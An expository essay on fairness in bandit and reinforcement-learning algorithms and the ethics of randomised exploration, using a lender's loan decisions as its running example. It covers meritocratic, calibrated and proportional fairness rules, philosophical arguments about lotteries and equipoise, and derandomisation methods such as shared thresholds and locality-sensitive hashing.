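The k³ and 2^d results describe worst cases. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds a much smaller loss from fairness under more favourable conditions, even though it imposes a stricter rule. Its example is a video platform that chooses which creator to show to each viewer. The platform may favour one creator over another only if that creator's expected reward is higher for that viewer. The rule must hold in every round for every possible viewer, including kinds who rarely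 or never appear.

The algorithm first chooses creators uniformly at random for a short period. After that, it rules out creators who are clearly worse for the current viewer, links those with close estimates into chains, and picks uniformly at random from the top chain. With a fixed number of creators and linear rewards, regret over T decisions grows as log² T, compared with log T without the fairness rule. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so over a million decisions the fair platform's regret is about 14 times as high, ignoring constants.

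The extra factor comes from what Zhang and Wang call a "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone". At decision t, the platform cannot safely rank two creators whose expected rewards differ by less than about √(log T / t). The share of viewers in this zone and the loss for each of them are both at most proportional to the zone's width, so the average loss at decision t is about (log T)/t. Adding this up over T decisions gives log² T. Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm following their rule can make the total loss grow more slowly.

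These results require near-ties to be rare and each creator to be clearly the best choice for some share of viewers. That is plausible for a platform that matches creators to viewers' tastes, but less so for a lender, because some applicants may be worse risks than others in every respect the lender can observe.

Zhang and Wang also show why three candidates are harder to treat fairly than two. If a learner finds that one of two candidates is not the best, the other must be. With three, it follows only that at least one of the other two is better. The rejected candidate may still be as good as one of those two, in which case it would be unfair to drop one and keep the other.

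### When a choice affects later choices

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the rule to Markov decision processes. In their example, a firm that hires from an unfamiliar group might lose productivity at first but attract a stronger pool of applicants later. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid the firm from favouring that group, so they compare actions by their long-term value, Q*(s, a). This is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In any state, one action may be chosen with higher probability than another only if its long-term value is higher.

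Never favouring a worse action can make learning exponentially slow. Jabbari and colleagues show this with a row of n states. From every state, the action "right" leads to the next one, and "left" leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Going right is better if the last state gives 1, but both actions are equally good everywhere if it gives 0.5. The learner cannot tell which is true until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose left or right with equal probability at every step. With 21 states it needs twenty "rights" in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, whereas an unconstrained learner could get there in 20. If there are k actions and only one leads forward, the time grows as kⁿ.

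There are two proposed ways to relax the rule. The first, *approximate-choice fairness*, lets the probability of choosing a worse action exceed that of a better one by up to α. This helps little, because the average time still grows exponentially with the number of states. If α is 0.1, the learner in the example can go right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the average time falls to about 346,000 steps.

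*Approximate-action fairness* lets the learner favour an action to any degree if the action's long-term value is no more than α below that of the alternatives. A firm could then prefer one group of applicants without proving that the group was better, but it would need good evidence that the group was not much worse. Two equally good groups could have very different chances under this version, which the original rule prevents.

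Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, satisfies approximate-action fairness. It treats a state as "known" once it has enough data to estimate the long-term value of every action there. In an unknown state, it takes a series of completely random actions, which is fair because every action is equally likely. In a known state, it first removes actions whose estimated value is too far below the best. Using only the remaining actions, it checks whether it can reach an unknown state quickly. If so, it goes there to explore. Otherwise, it exploits what it knows. Most faster algorithms rely on optimism about whatever is uncertain, whereas fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty".

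The time Fair-E³ needs grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the learner looks. The guarantee includes a factor of k^(1/(1−γ)). With k = 2 actions, this factor is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and more than 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that any approximate-action fair algorithm must have an exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee is therefore of little practical use to a firm whose decisions have effects many steps later, and such delayed effects motivated the move from bandits to MDPs.

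### Whether training should be exempt

Jabbari and colleagues reject requiring fairness only after the learner has finished training, although this would be much easier, because the people who encounter the system during training may be badly mistreated, and training may be long or never end. They also doubt that a rule could safely exempt even a small share of decisions. If a lender may be unfair in 1% of its decisions, it could treat every member of a group unfairly if that group makes up 1% of applicants.

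Their argument against a general exemption is strong, but the strict rule also has drawbacks for the people in training. It makes training longer, and during that time the lender must sometimes give a loan to C when it knows that E is a better risk. In the row of states, the early population that the rule is meant to protect goes through two million coin tosses.

The rule also permits some one-sided favouring. A firm could hire group 1's candidate whenever that candidate is better, and toss a coin whenever group 2's candidate is better. This complies with the rule because the worse candidate never has the higher chance. But if each group has the better candidate half the time, group 1 gets 75% of the jobs. Jabbari and colleagues call this "conditional discrimination" and describe their rule as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

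*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) is a more recent attempt to measure such patterns. It extends the MDP to record individuals and groups, then computes several measures of fairness over time. The framework presents policies with different trade-offs between fairness and performance, and the people responsible choose among them. In its tests on hiring and fraud detection, neither individual nor group fairness necessarily implied the other. FAReL does not offer the guarantee that Jabbari and colleagues want, which covers every step of training.

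### Chances that follow the odds of being best

Once the lender knows the repayment rates, meritocratic fairness permits it to give every loan to a candidate with a rate of 80% and none to a candidate with 79%. It also permits an even lottery between candidates with rates of 80% and 20%. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues object to both in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017) and propose two conditions to address them.

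*Smooth fairness* limits how much two similar options' chances of being chosen can differ. In one version, the difference may be at most twice the distance between the options' reward distributions, plus a small allowance. If the reward is whether a loan is repaid, this distance is the difference between the repayment rates. With rates of 80% and 79%, the chances could therefore differ by at most 0.02 plus the allowance.

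*Calibrated fairness* requires each option's chance of being chosen to equal the probability that it would turn out best. Liu and colleagues give the example of one option that always pays 1 and another that pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The safe option pays more on average (1.0 against 0.8), so a lender following the meritocratic rule could always choose it. But the risky option turns out better 40% of the time, so calibrated fairness requires choosing it with probability 0.4.

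Their algorithm adds a step to Thompson sampling. After drawing a plausible repayment rate for each candidate, it simulates whether that candidate would repay, and lends to one who does, breaking ties at random. If the true rates are 80% and 60%, ordinary Thompson sampling eventually gives nearly every loan to the first candidate, while this version eventually gives the first candidate 60% of loans and the second 40%. The lender therefore receives an average of 0.08 fewer repayments per loan than if it always chose the first candidate, however much the algorithm learns. To satisfy smooth fairness for the true rates, the algorithm also needs an initial period in which every candidate has an equal chance, and halving the allowance makes that period four times as long.

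### Chances in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, are concerned with websites that promote music, articles or products. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns which album gets the most clicks and then shows only that one, even if others are almost as popular. They propose giving each option a share of attention in proportion to its merit:

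π(a) = f(μ_a) / Σ_b f(μ_b),

where the designer chooses the merit function f. If merit is simply the repayment rate, candidates with rates of 80% and 60% have chances of 0.57 and 0.43. A steeper function favours the better candidate more. With f(μ) = exp(μ/0.1), the formula is the same as softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and the chances are 0.88 and 0.12. The difference from ordinary softmax is that fairness depends on the true averages and not on the learner's current estimates.

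Wang and colleagues measure *fairness regret*, the total gap between the chances the learner gives each option and the chances it should have given. Their algorithms keep both fairness regret and reward regret to about √(KT) for K options and T decisions. Liu and colleagues' bound on their own version of fairness regret is (KT)^(2/3), though their algorithm also has to meet the smoothness condition in every round. With two options and a million decisions, Wang and colleagues' bound is about 1,400 and Liu and colleagues' is about 16,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues' result requires that no option's merit is close to zero and that merit does not change too sharply with reward. If either condition fails, fairness regret can grow in proportion to T. Their reward regret excludes the permanent loss from sharing, because they compare the learner only with the best fair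 policy.

*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* extends proportional shares to choosing several candidates at once, when the learner sees only how the whole team performed. The 2026 paper measures merit by a version of the Shapley value, a candidate's average contribution across possible teams. In its experiments, an algorithm designed to find the best team selected the top candidates much more often than their merit justified and hardly selected the rest, while an even lottery selected candidates without regard to merit.

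### A regulator who recognises unfairness

Liu's and Wang's rules, like the meritocratic one, derive fairness from the reward the learner is trying to maximise. Gillen, Jung and colleagues argue in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) that fairness and reward can conflict. For example, a college might want to favour disadvantaged applicants even if it expects them to get lower grades. They return to the Lipschitz condition, under which two candidates' chances in the same round may differ by no more than the distance between their files.

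The learner starts with no information about this distance except that it is a *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives each characteristic, or combination of characteristics, a fixed weight. After each round, a regulator looks at the candidates and their chances and identifies every pair that the learner treated too differently, without saying by how much.

The learner has to balance two ways of guessing the distance. If it assumes one in the middle of those still possible, it learns quickly because each complaint rules out many alternatives. If it assumes the one that permits the most profit, it earns more when it is right but may learn little when it is wrong. Over T rounds, Gillen and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to about √T, while the number of serious violations grows only with the logarithm of T. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the candidates.

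The regulator's task would be demanding in practice because it includes checking every pair in every round. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) removes the assumption about the form of the distance and still keeps regret and the number of violations small relative to the length of the run. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) combines the judgments of several auditors, who may disagree. Both papers study classification, in which each person gets a separate decision, so their results do not apply directly to candidates who compete for one loan.

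### What two identical candidates are owed

The table compares the four rules. The two right-hand columns concern candidates who repay 80% and 60% of the time, after the lender has learned these rates and chosen the most profitable policy each rule permits. The entries for Gillen and colleagues' rule are based on an assumed distance of 0.1 between the two files.

| Rule | Two identical candidates | Chances at 80% and 60% | Repayments lost per loan |
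|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic (Joseph and colleagues) | Equal chances in every round, with probability 1 − δ | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Smooth and calibrated (Liu and colleagues) | Chances within a small allowance in every round, with probability 1 − δ | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Proportional to repayment rate (Wang and colleagues) | Equal chances as the target, with temporary differences counted as fairness regret | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.086 |
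| Unknown metric (Gillen and colleagues) | Equal chances within each round | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.09 |

The rule in the last row, from Gillen and colleagues, treats candidates as identical when their files match, so A and B must have equal chances whatever the lender believes about repayment. The other rules use expected rewards or their distributions instead, so they also protect two candidates with very different files who are equally likely to repay. That protection is harder to guarantee during learning, because a lender can see at once whether two files match but has to make loans to find out whether two repayment rates do.

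## Whether an equal chance is fair treatment

A lender with only one loan to give can offer two applicants equal chances but not equal results. Philosophers disagree about whether an equal chance is fair treatment or only the best available substitute for it. The question is harder for a lender that explores, because it often chooses at random even when it could lend to both applicants.

### Why a draw can be fairer than a choice

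*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) used a case of this kind against the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal need of it. The kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the other patient gets 0. Giving it to either patient produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin produces an expected total of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1, which is also 1. On Harsanyi's axioms all three options are equally good, because a random mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than either. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both patients a chance.

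Someone who agrees with Diamond has to explain what the loser gains, since one patient still goes without a kidney. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes the question harder by considering a device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise assigns it to one of two people with equal odds. If c is 0.05, each patient's chance of getting the kidney falls from 0.5 to 0.475. Anyone who thinks the draw has value in itself, beyond breaking ties or avoiding a biased judge, should accept some c above zero. *Rational Bargaining* is sceptical, since only one person can have the item in the end.

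*Fairness* (Broome, 1991) bases the case for lotteries on *claims*. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, perhaps because of need, a right or a debt of gratitude. The paper holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, it can give them equal outcomes only by giving the kidney to neither. That would be perfectly fair, but it would waste a kidney that could save a life. If the hospital rightly decides that saving a life matters more, a lottery still treats the patients equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance. It is fairer than choosing one of them outright, but less fair than withholding the kidney from both.

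Some critics take Broome to mean that a chance of a kidney is itself a small share of the good, and reasonably object that the loser of the draw has received nothing. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, argues that this misreads the theory. Broome needs only the weaker claim that giving people chances is one way of treating them, which a hospital can do equally or unequally.

On this view, a lender that refuses everyone with the same file as A and B treats them both perfectly fairly, even if it refuses them out of ignorance. A lender that explores by approving only one of them gives up some of that fairness and must show a benefit that makes up for the loss.

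When claims differ in strength, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims better chances but still gives those with weaker claims some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would let the first person die about once in a thousand draws. Piller agrees that this would be wrong but denies that Broome's theory requires it. On that theory, fairness depends on the result as well as the chances, and a win for a much weaker claim is very unfair. When one claim is much stronger, satisfying it is therefore fairer than holding the lottery. When the claims are nearly equal, giving the person with the slightly weaker claim no chance seems harder to defend.

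### Lotteries over predictions

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to algorithms that rank people for jobs, medical treatment or public benefits. They turn it into two conditions: people with stronger claims must have a higher chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. A system that gives k places to the k highest scores breaks both, because the person just below the cutoff and the person at the bottom both have no chance. An even lottery breaks the first condition.

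A full weighted lottery can leave the decision-maker worse off, so the researchers propose a partial one. With 100 places and 400 applicants, for example, the top 50 applicants get places outright and the next 100 enter the lottery for the other 50. In the researchers' simulations, this design reduced the share of selected people who turned out well by less than 5 percentage points.

They also argue that a decision-maker rarely knows the strength of anyone's claim and has to predict it from other people's records, so always following the prediction means repeating the same mistakes about the same people. Jain and colleagues tested a lottery on Swiss data from 2003 about unemployed people. The aim was to direct help to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over three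 types of model. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this by only 0.8%.

Another version of the lottery uses disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help outright, and the rest had chances in proportion to the number of models that placed them there. With one type of model, this lottery decided about a third of the places, and 64.1% of the choices were right, compared with 64.3% without it. They suggest that a loss this small may not be real, since it can lie within the uncertainty of the predictions.

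These odds resemble those of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the learner's estimated probability that it is the best. But Jain and colleagues note that reinforcement learning research mostly uses randomness to help one decision-maker learn and increase its own utility, whereas they use it to respect people's claims. The two purposes eventually lead to different decisions. Suppose one kind of loan applicant repays 71% of the time and another 69%, and lending is profitable above 70%. With enough data, Thompson sampling approves nearly everyone of the first kind and refuses nearly everyone of the second. Under Broome's theory, the second kind would still get a chance if loans were scarce, because their claim is only slightly weaker.

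### How far an exploration draw resembles a fair lottery

The defence of lotteries assumes either that people have equal claims or that their chances match the strength of their claims. A and B meet this condition because their files are identical and they face the same odds on the same day. The odds are harder to justify when people's files differ. Under epsilon-greedy with an ε of 0.1, everyone whose kind of file currently looks profitable has a 0.95 chance of a loan, and everyone else has a 0.05 chance. An applicant who is almost certain to repay therefore has the same odds as one whose file looks barely profitable.

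Thompson sampling gives better odds to better risks when the lender has the same amount of data about them, but the odds also depend on how many similar people have applied before. The lender from earlier profits when the repayment rate exceeds 70%. An 80% repayment record gives an applicant a much better chance with that lender after 100 loans than after 10. With a 60% record, the chance falls from 0.21 after 10 loans to about 0.015 after 100. A short record therefore hurts good applicants and helps bad ones. This makes sense for a lender that wants to learn, but an applicant's claim to a loan doesn't weaken because few similar people have applied.

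Scarcity is a bigger difficulty. The hospital holds a lottery because it cannot give both patients the kidney. A lender that decides on each application separately can often approve both A and B, which treats them equally and gives both what they asked for. Jain and colleagues limit their argument to scarce goods. They reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court has to judge each defendant separately. A lender with enough money to approve every creditworthy applicant is in a similar position.

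An exploring lender can afford only limited losses, so it has to ration its trial loans. If it can risk 100 of them and has 1,000 applicants with the same doubtful file, a draw among them is very like the hospital's lottery. No such scarcity can justify randomly refusing someone who looks like a good risk, because approving that person would be profitable on current estimates and the lender learns nothing from refusing. With ε at 0.1, epsilon-greedy refuses about 50 of every 1,000 such applicants, which benefits neither the lender nor later applicants.

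Thompson sampling has the same flaw. When 8 of 10 borrowers with the same file have repaid, it refuses 31% of new applicants with that file, although its mean estimate of their repayment rate is 75%, above the bar. The flaw comes from applying a general rule to a problem in which one action, refusal, provides no information. A lender could avoid it by exploring only through extra approvals. Wei's best policy for a lender that values early rewards more does this without randomising.

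It also matters whether the people who bear the risk share in the benefit. Both patients in the kidney lottery have a chance of getting the kidney. Exploration produces information, which mainly benefits the lender and later applicants, while early applicants bear more of the burden of producing it. A trial loan at least gives A what A applied for, though a default could damage A's credit record, whereas a random refusal gives A nothing. People who use a system repeatedly, such as the HeartSteps users, benefit more because data from today's message can improve tomorrow's. Most borrowers do not apply often enough to make up their losses this way.

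Finally, people usually do not know about the draw. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) examined autonomous experimentation, in which an AI system itself runs experiments on its users. They judged it by three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (distributing the risk fairly). They considered these questions urgent because large populations depend on the infrastructure involved, such as transport and healthcare, and warned that some common safeguards can be hard to apply to such systems. Consent may be one example. A trial patient can agree to a treatment plan with known odds, but a Thompson sampler can change the odds after every result, so an applicant would have to agree to a procedure whose odds nobody can state in advance. According to Microsoft's page for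 the wider project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, there had been very little public debate about how these experiments are designed or whom they affect.

Lack of consent is a weaker objection to exploration than it first appears. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* notes the irony that doctors do not need informed consent to treat patients with unvalidated therapies. Similarly, a lender can impose an untested cut-off on every applicant without asking any of them. Requiring consent only when the lender randomises could discourage it from finding out whether the cut-off is any good. The stronger objection is that a random draw can disadvantage A for other people's benefit, which A might have refused if asked.

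### When random assignment stops being defensible

Medicine has a more developed answer to the problem of harming some people in order to learn. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that patients should receive the best proven treatment whenever feasible, but anyone in a randomised trial may get the treatment that turns out to be worse. The usual justification is *equipoise*, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. As long as this uncertainty is genuine, the trial does not knowingly disadvantage anyone.

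*Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* distinguishes two versions of equipoise. Charles Fried's version, *theoretical equipoise*, requires the individual investigator to have no preference between the treatments. Benjamin Freedman's later version, *clinical equipoise*, depends instead on the medical community. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* quotes Freedman's definition as "genuine uncertainty within the expert medical community". A doctor who privately favours one treatment can therefore still enrol patients, provided that qualified colleagues disagree. The philosopher Nicolas Fillion adds that the trial must be able to disturb the equipoise, so uncertainty alone would not justify a trial whose results could not change anybody's mind.

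Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε eventually fails every version of this test. The table uses the same lender and repayment records as before.

| Repaid so far | Probability that refusing is better for the lender | Chance of refusal under epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Chance of refusal under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.014 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| 800 of 1,000 | less than one in a billion | 0.05 | less than one in a billion |

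After a thousand loans, the epsilon-greedy lender still refuses one applicant in twenty, although its data leave practically no doubt that refusal is the worse decision. The only remaining argument for these refusals is that repayment rates might change. That could justify continuing to test an action, but here the loans the lender is already making would show any change.

Thompson sampling chooses an action less often as the evidence against it grows. In medicine, statisticians call designs that shift the odds towards the better-performing treatment *response-adaptive randomisation*, and they disagree about whether such designs satisfy equipoise. Critics object that unequal odds reveal a preference. Assigning 80% of patients to treatment 1 seems to imply that the other 20% are getting something worse. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* disputes two assumptions behind this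 objection: that the odds express a single agent's beliefs about the treatments, and that equipoise requires those beliefs to be evenly balanced.

A defender of Thompson sampling cannot use the reply about odds and beliefs, because the sampler's odds are exactly its current probabilities that each action is the best. The defender must instead argue that equipoise can exist without an even balance of opinion. *Rejoinder* (2026) makes this case against Begg, who calls response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". Suppose 40% of experts favour a treatment. If those experts may ethically give it to all their own patients, it cannot be unethical for a trial to give it to some patients at random. On this view, random assignment remains defensible as long as a reasonable minority still favours the option. Thompson sampling roughly follows such a rule, because the chance of choosing an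 action becomes tiny once almost nothing in the data supports it. It has no sharp stopping point, so a designer who wanted one would have to add it, for example by dropping any action with less than a 5% probability of being the best.

The comparison is weaker for lending. Disagreement among experts is a check on any one expert's mistakes, but a single model's estimate of its uncertainty is reliable only if the model itself is sound. If the lender has assumed the wrong relation between income and repayment, the model's predictions can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is very low.

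The other problem is more serious. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, so uncertainty about the better treatment is uncertainty about what is good for the patient. The lender, however, is uncertain about its own profit. It may not know whether approving A would make money, but it knows that A would rather have the loan. Equipoise can therefore justify exploration when the reward measures the person's own good, as with HeartSteps, or when the person has no strong preference between the options, as might happen with two similar loans. It cannot justify a random refusal, because the lender knowingly disadvantages A. Any defence of the refusal would have to rest on scarcity or the benefit to others.

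### The arbitrariness of consistent models

The fixed model that critics usually compare with exploration gives A and B the same answer, but that answer can depend on which training sample happened to be drawn. Cooper and colleagues trained many models of one type on different samples of the COMPAS data. If a separate random pick among those models decided each case, about half of the people would face a disagreement rate above 0.3, and nearly a quarter would face one close to 0.5, compared with 0.095 for the epsilon-greedy lender.

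A lender that uses one fixed model still gives A and B the same decision, but that decision is arbitrary, because a slightly different sample of past borrowers would have reversed it for both.

A single arbitrary refusal may not wrong anyone. A lender that uses a poor model loses profitable customers, but it hardly owes applicants a duty to run efficiently, and B can apply elsewhere. That changes if other lenders use the same model, because they will make the same mistakes about the same people. Jain and colleagues build on earlier work on such repeated mistakes by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, HireVue.

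Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer interviews a quarter of them. If the employers use identical rankings, 75% of the applicants get no interviews. If each employer held its own even lottery, that share would be 0.75³, or about 42%. An even lottery ignores merit, but a partial one can provide some of the same benefit. Jain and colleagues found that, with three or more decision-makers each selecting a quarter of applicants, a lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%. Exploration could have a similar effect. If ten lenders would all refuse B, but each independently approves such applicants one time in ten, B has a 65% chance of at least one offer. If the lenders share a system that makes one draw for all ten, the chance is 10%.

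Cooper and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no lottery. A large set of models votes, and the system makes no prediction if they disagree too much. On a dataset for predicting income, one version of the method would have had an error rate close to 40% on the cases it set aside, compared with 8% on the cases it kept and 17% for an ordinary model. Many of the arbitrary decisions would therefore also have been wrong. But someone must still decide the cases set aside, and there can be many. If 75% agreement were required, models of this type would have made no prediction for almost half of the people in COMPAS. A lender could pass these cases to a loan officer, at some expense. It could also hold a lottery among them, which would provide new data about the people it understands least.

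A deliberate draw may be better than an accidental one. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that when people have equal claims, an organiser may have reason to prefer a constructed lottery to a "natural" one that might be biased. The sample of borrowers on which a lender happens to train its model is a kind of natural lottery. Nobody chose its odds, and they may be worse for some groups. In the income data, Cooper and colleagues found that predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women, although they rarely saw such differences elsewhere. With a deliberate draw, the lender can set equal odds, record them and let an auditor check them. Ordinary human inconsistency lacks this advantage. Jain and colleagues point out that judges often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but that social biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on people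 from marginalised groups.

The arbitrariness of fixed models weakens the case against exploration, but it does not make every exploration draw acceptable. A lender that draws lots chooses the odds, so it must justify them to B. It cannot do so by pointing out that a badly trained model might also have refused B. A lender with a fixed model can retrain it a hundred times to see which decisions change. If it then continues to treat those decisions as if they rested on evidence, it is responsible for that choice too.

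### Public objections to experiments

The public sometimes objects even to lotteries designed purely for fairness. The English city of Brighton and Hove had already caused an outcry by using one to allocate school places when Saunders wrote. Experiments add a complication, because the organiser draws lots to learn something.

Meyer and colleagues (2019) tested reactions to such experiments in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes their main result. People often approved of an organisation giving everyone untested policy A, and of giving everyone untested policy B, but disapproved of a random comparison to find out which was better, even when they had no reason to prefer A to B. This also happened when every option, including the two that were not experiments, treated people unequally and at random, so a dislike of randomness or inequality cannot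 fully explain the result.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their own studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. They also found an error in Meyer and colleagues' statistical analysis. When they corrected it, the special dislike of experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested, out of nine.

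The disagreement is partly about what to compare the experiment with. Suppose that 20 people in 100 object to policy A and a different 20 object to policy B. An experiment that tests both policies could then have 40 opponents, even if nobody objects to experiments as such. To show an aversion to experimentation itself, researchers must find people who accept both policies but still reject the experiment.

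Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Meyer, tested two explanations in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. The first is that people object to an experiment only when they object to something in it. The second is that they can object even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The results supported the second explanation. This makes it likely that some people do object to experimenting itself, though the correction by Dietvorst and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the effect is as large or as general as the 2019 studies suggested.

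The objection to randomised experiments is widespread, but that does not make it sound. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that organisations such as hospitals, schools and businesses often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control the means of finding out how their policies affect people. A lender that refuses everyone below an untested cut-off also risks harming them, and it will never discover which refusals were mistakes.

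That argument is strongest when nobody yet knows which policy is better, as in Meyer's scenarios. It gives little support to a lender that has seen 800 of 1,000 borrowers repay and still refuses one applicant in twenty at random. Someone who doesn't mind experiments could still object to these refusals, because the lender has good reason to think they are wrong.

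## Ways to make exploration more consistent

A lender with a good reason to explore can still choose how it makes its random draws, whom it includes in them and how much it learns by other means. These choices affect how often A and B get different decisions. Each remedy has a drawback, and some protect A and B without helping people whose files differ slightly.

### One draw for many people

Suppose a policy gives one applicant a 0.50 chance of a loan and another a 0.52 chance. If the lender makes a separate random draw for each applicant, the two get different decisions half the time. Nearly all of this inconsistency comes from the separate draws, because the applicants' chances barely differ.

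*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) studies how to replace a random policy with a yes-or-no rule that the decision-maker draws once and then applies to everyone. In the simplest version, the lender picks one threshold at random between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance of approval is at least that high. The applicant with a 0.52 chance still gets the loan 52% of the time. But the applicants with chances of 0.50 and 0.52 now get different decisions only when the threshold falls between those two values, which happens 2% of the time. A and B have equal chances, so they always get the same decision.

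Wu and colleagues prove that no other method preserves individual fairness better. A shared threshold also prevents reversals, in which the applicant with the lower chance gets the loan and the other does not.

The drawback of a shared threshold is that one unlucky draw affects every applicant. If 1,000 applicants each have a 0.50 chance, separate draws result in about 500 approvals, give or take 16, while a shared threshold results in either 1,000 or none. The problem is milder when applicants' chances vary, but it persists however many applicants there are. If their chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share who get a loan is equally likely to be anything from none to all.

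A single threshold also usually stops the lender from exploring. Under epsilon-greedy with an ε of 0.1, applicants who look unprofitable have a 0.05 chance of getting a loan. A threshold above 0.05 excludes them all, so a lender that draws its threshold once and never changes it has a 95% chance of never lending to any of them. To keep learning, it has to draw a new threshold from time to time.

### Thresholds from a hash function

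A *hash function* turns a record into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same record. Wu and colleagues examine an earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan that sorts files into buckets and uses a hash function to give each bucket its own threshold. The thresholds of any two buckets are independent, so good and bad luck average out across buckets. A and B always fall into the same bucket, so they get the same decision. But people with slightly different files may fall into different buckets. If this happens to the applicants with chances of 0.50 and 0.52, they again get different decisions half the time. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some populations, this method treats every pair of different people almost as inconsistently as coin tosses would, even if the original policy was fair.

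Their own method adds a *locality-sensitive hash*, which puts two people in different buckets with a probability equal to the distance between them. Suppose the two applicants are 0.02 apart. They share a bucket 98% of the time, and then they get different outcomes only if the threshold falls between their chances, which happens 2% of the time. When they are in different buckets, their outcomes differ half the time. The overall probability of different outcomes is therefore 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 3%.

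| Type of draw | Different decisions, both chances 0.50 and identical files | Different decisions, chances 0.50 and 0.52 | Approvals among 1,000 people with a 0.50 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each person | 50% | 50% | 500, give or take 16 |
| One shared threshold | 0 | 2% | 0 or 1,000 |
| Independent thresholds for 1,000 equal buckets | 0 | 50% | 500, give or take 16 |
| Locality-sensitive hash with 100 equal buckets | 0 | 3% | 500, give or take 50 |

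The figures for the locality-sensitive hash are averages over many possible rules, but the lender uses only one. In a worked example, Wu and colleagues start from a policy in which two people's chances differ by no more than their distance. With probability at least three-quarters, the rule the lender draws gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05.

The method needs a similarity metric that has a suitable hash, and some don't. But the hash can use different information from the prediction. For example, a regulator could choose the characteristics that decide who shares a threshold, while the lender predicts repayment from whatever information gives the most accurate results.

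Some unfairness between near neighbours remains whenever the lender chooses from a finite list of yes-or-no rules. If it picks at random from 100 equally spaced thresholds, it uses the threshold 0.50 for 1% of the time, so people with chances just below and just above 0.50 get different decisions at least 1% of the time, however similar they are. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that with n equally likely rules, at least one of which approves some people and refuses others, the remaining inconsistency is at least 1/n for some pairs of arbitrarily similar people. A longer list reduces this inconsistency. It does not affect A and B, because no rule based on the file can separate them.

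### Fixing each person's assignment

Companies that run online experiments often hash an identifier instead of a file. The lender could hash a customer number together with the name of the experiment, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and approve the customer if that number is below their approval probability. As long as the policy stays the same, the customer gets the same answer on every visit.

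Using the same draw for all of a customer's applications prevents a refused customer from reapplying until a draw succeeds. Wu and colleagues similarly note that even a random classifier that is right 99% of the time in each case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts.

But it does not make the decisions for A and B more consistent with each other. They have different customer numbers, so their disagreement rate is still 2p(1 − p). If B is the one refused, B is now refused every time.

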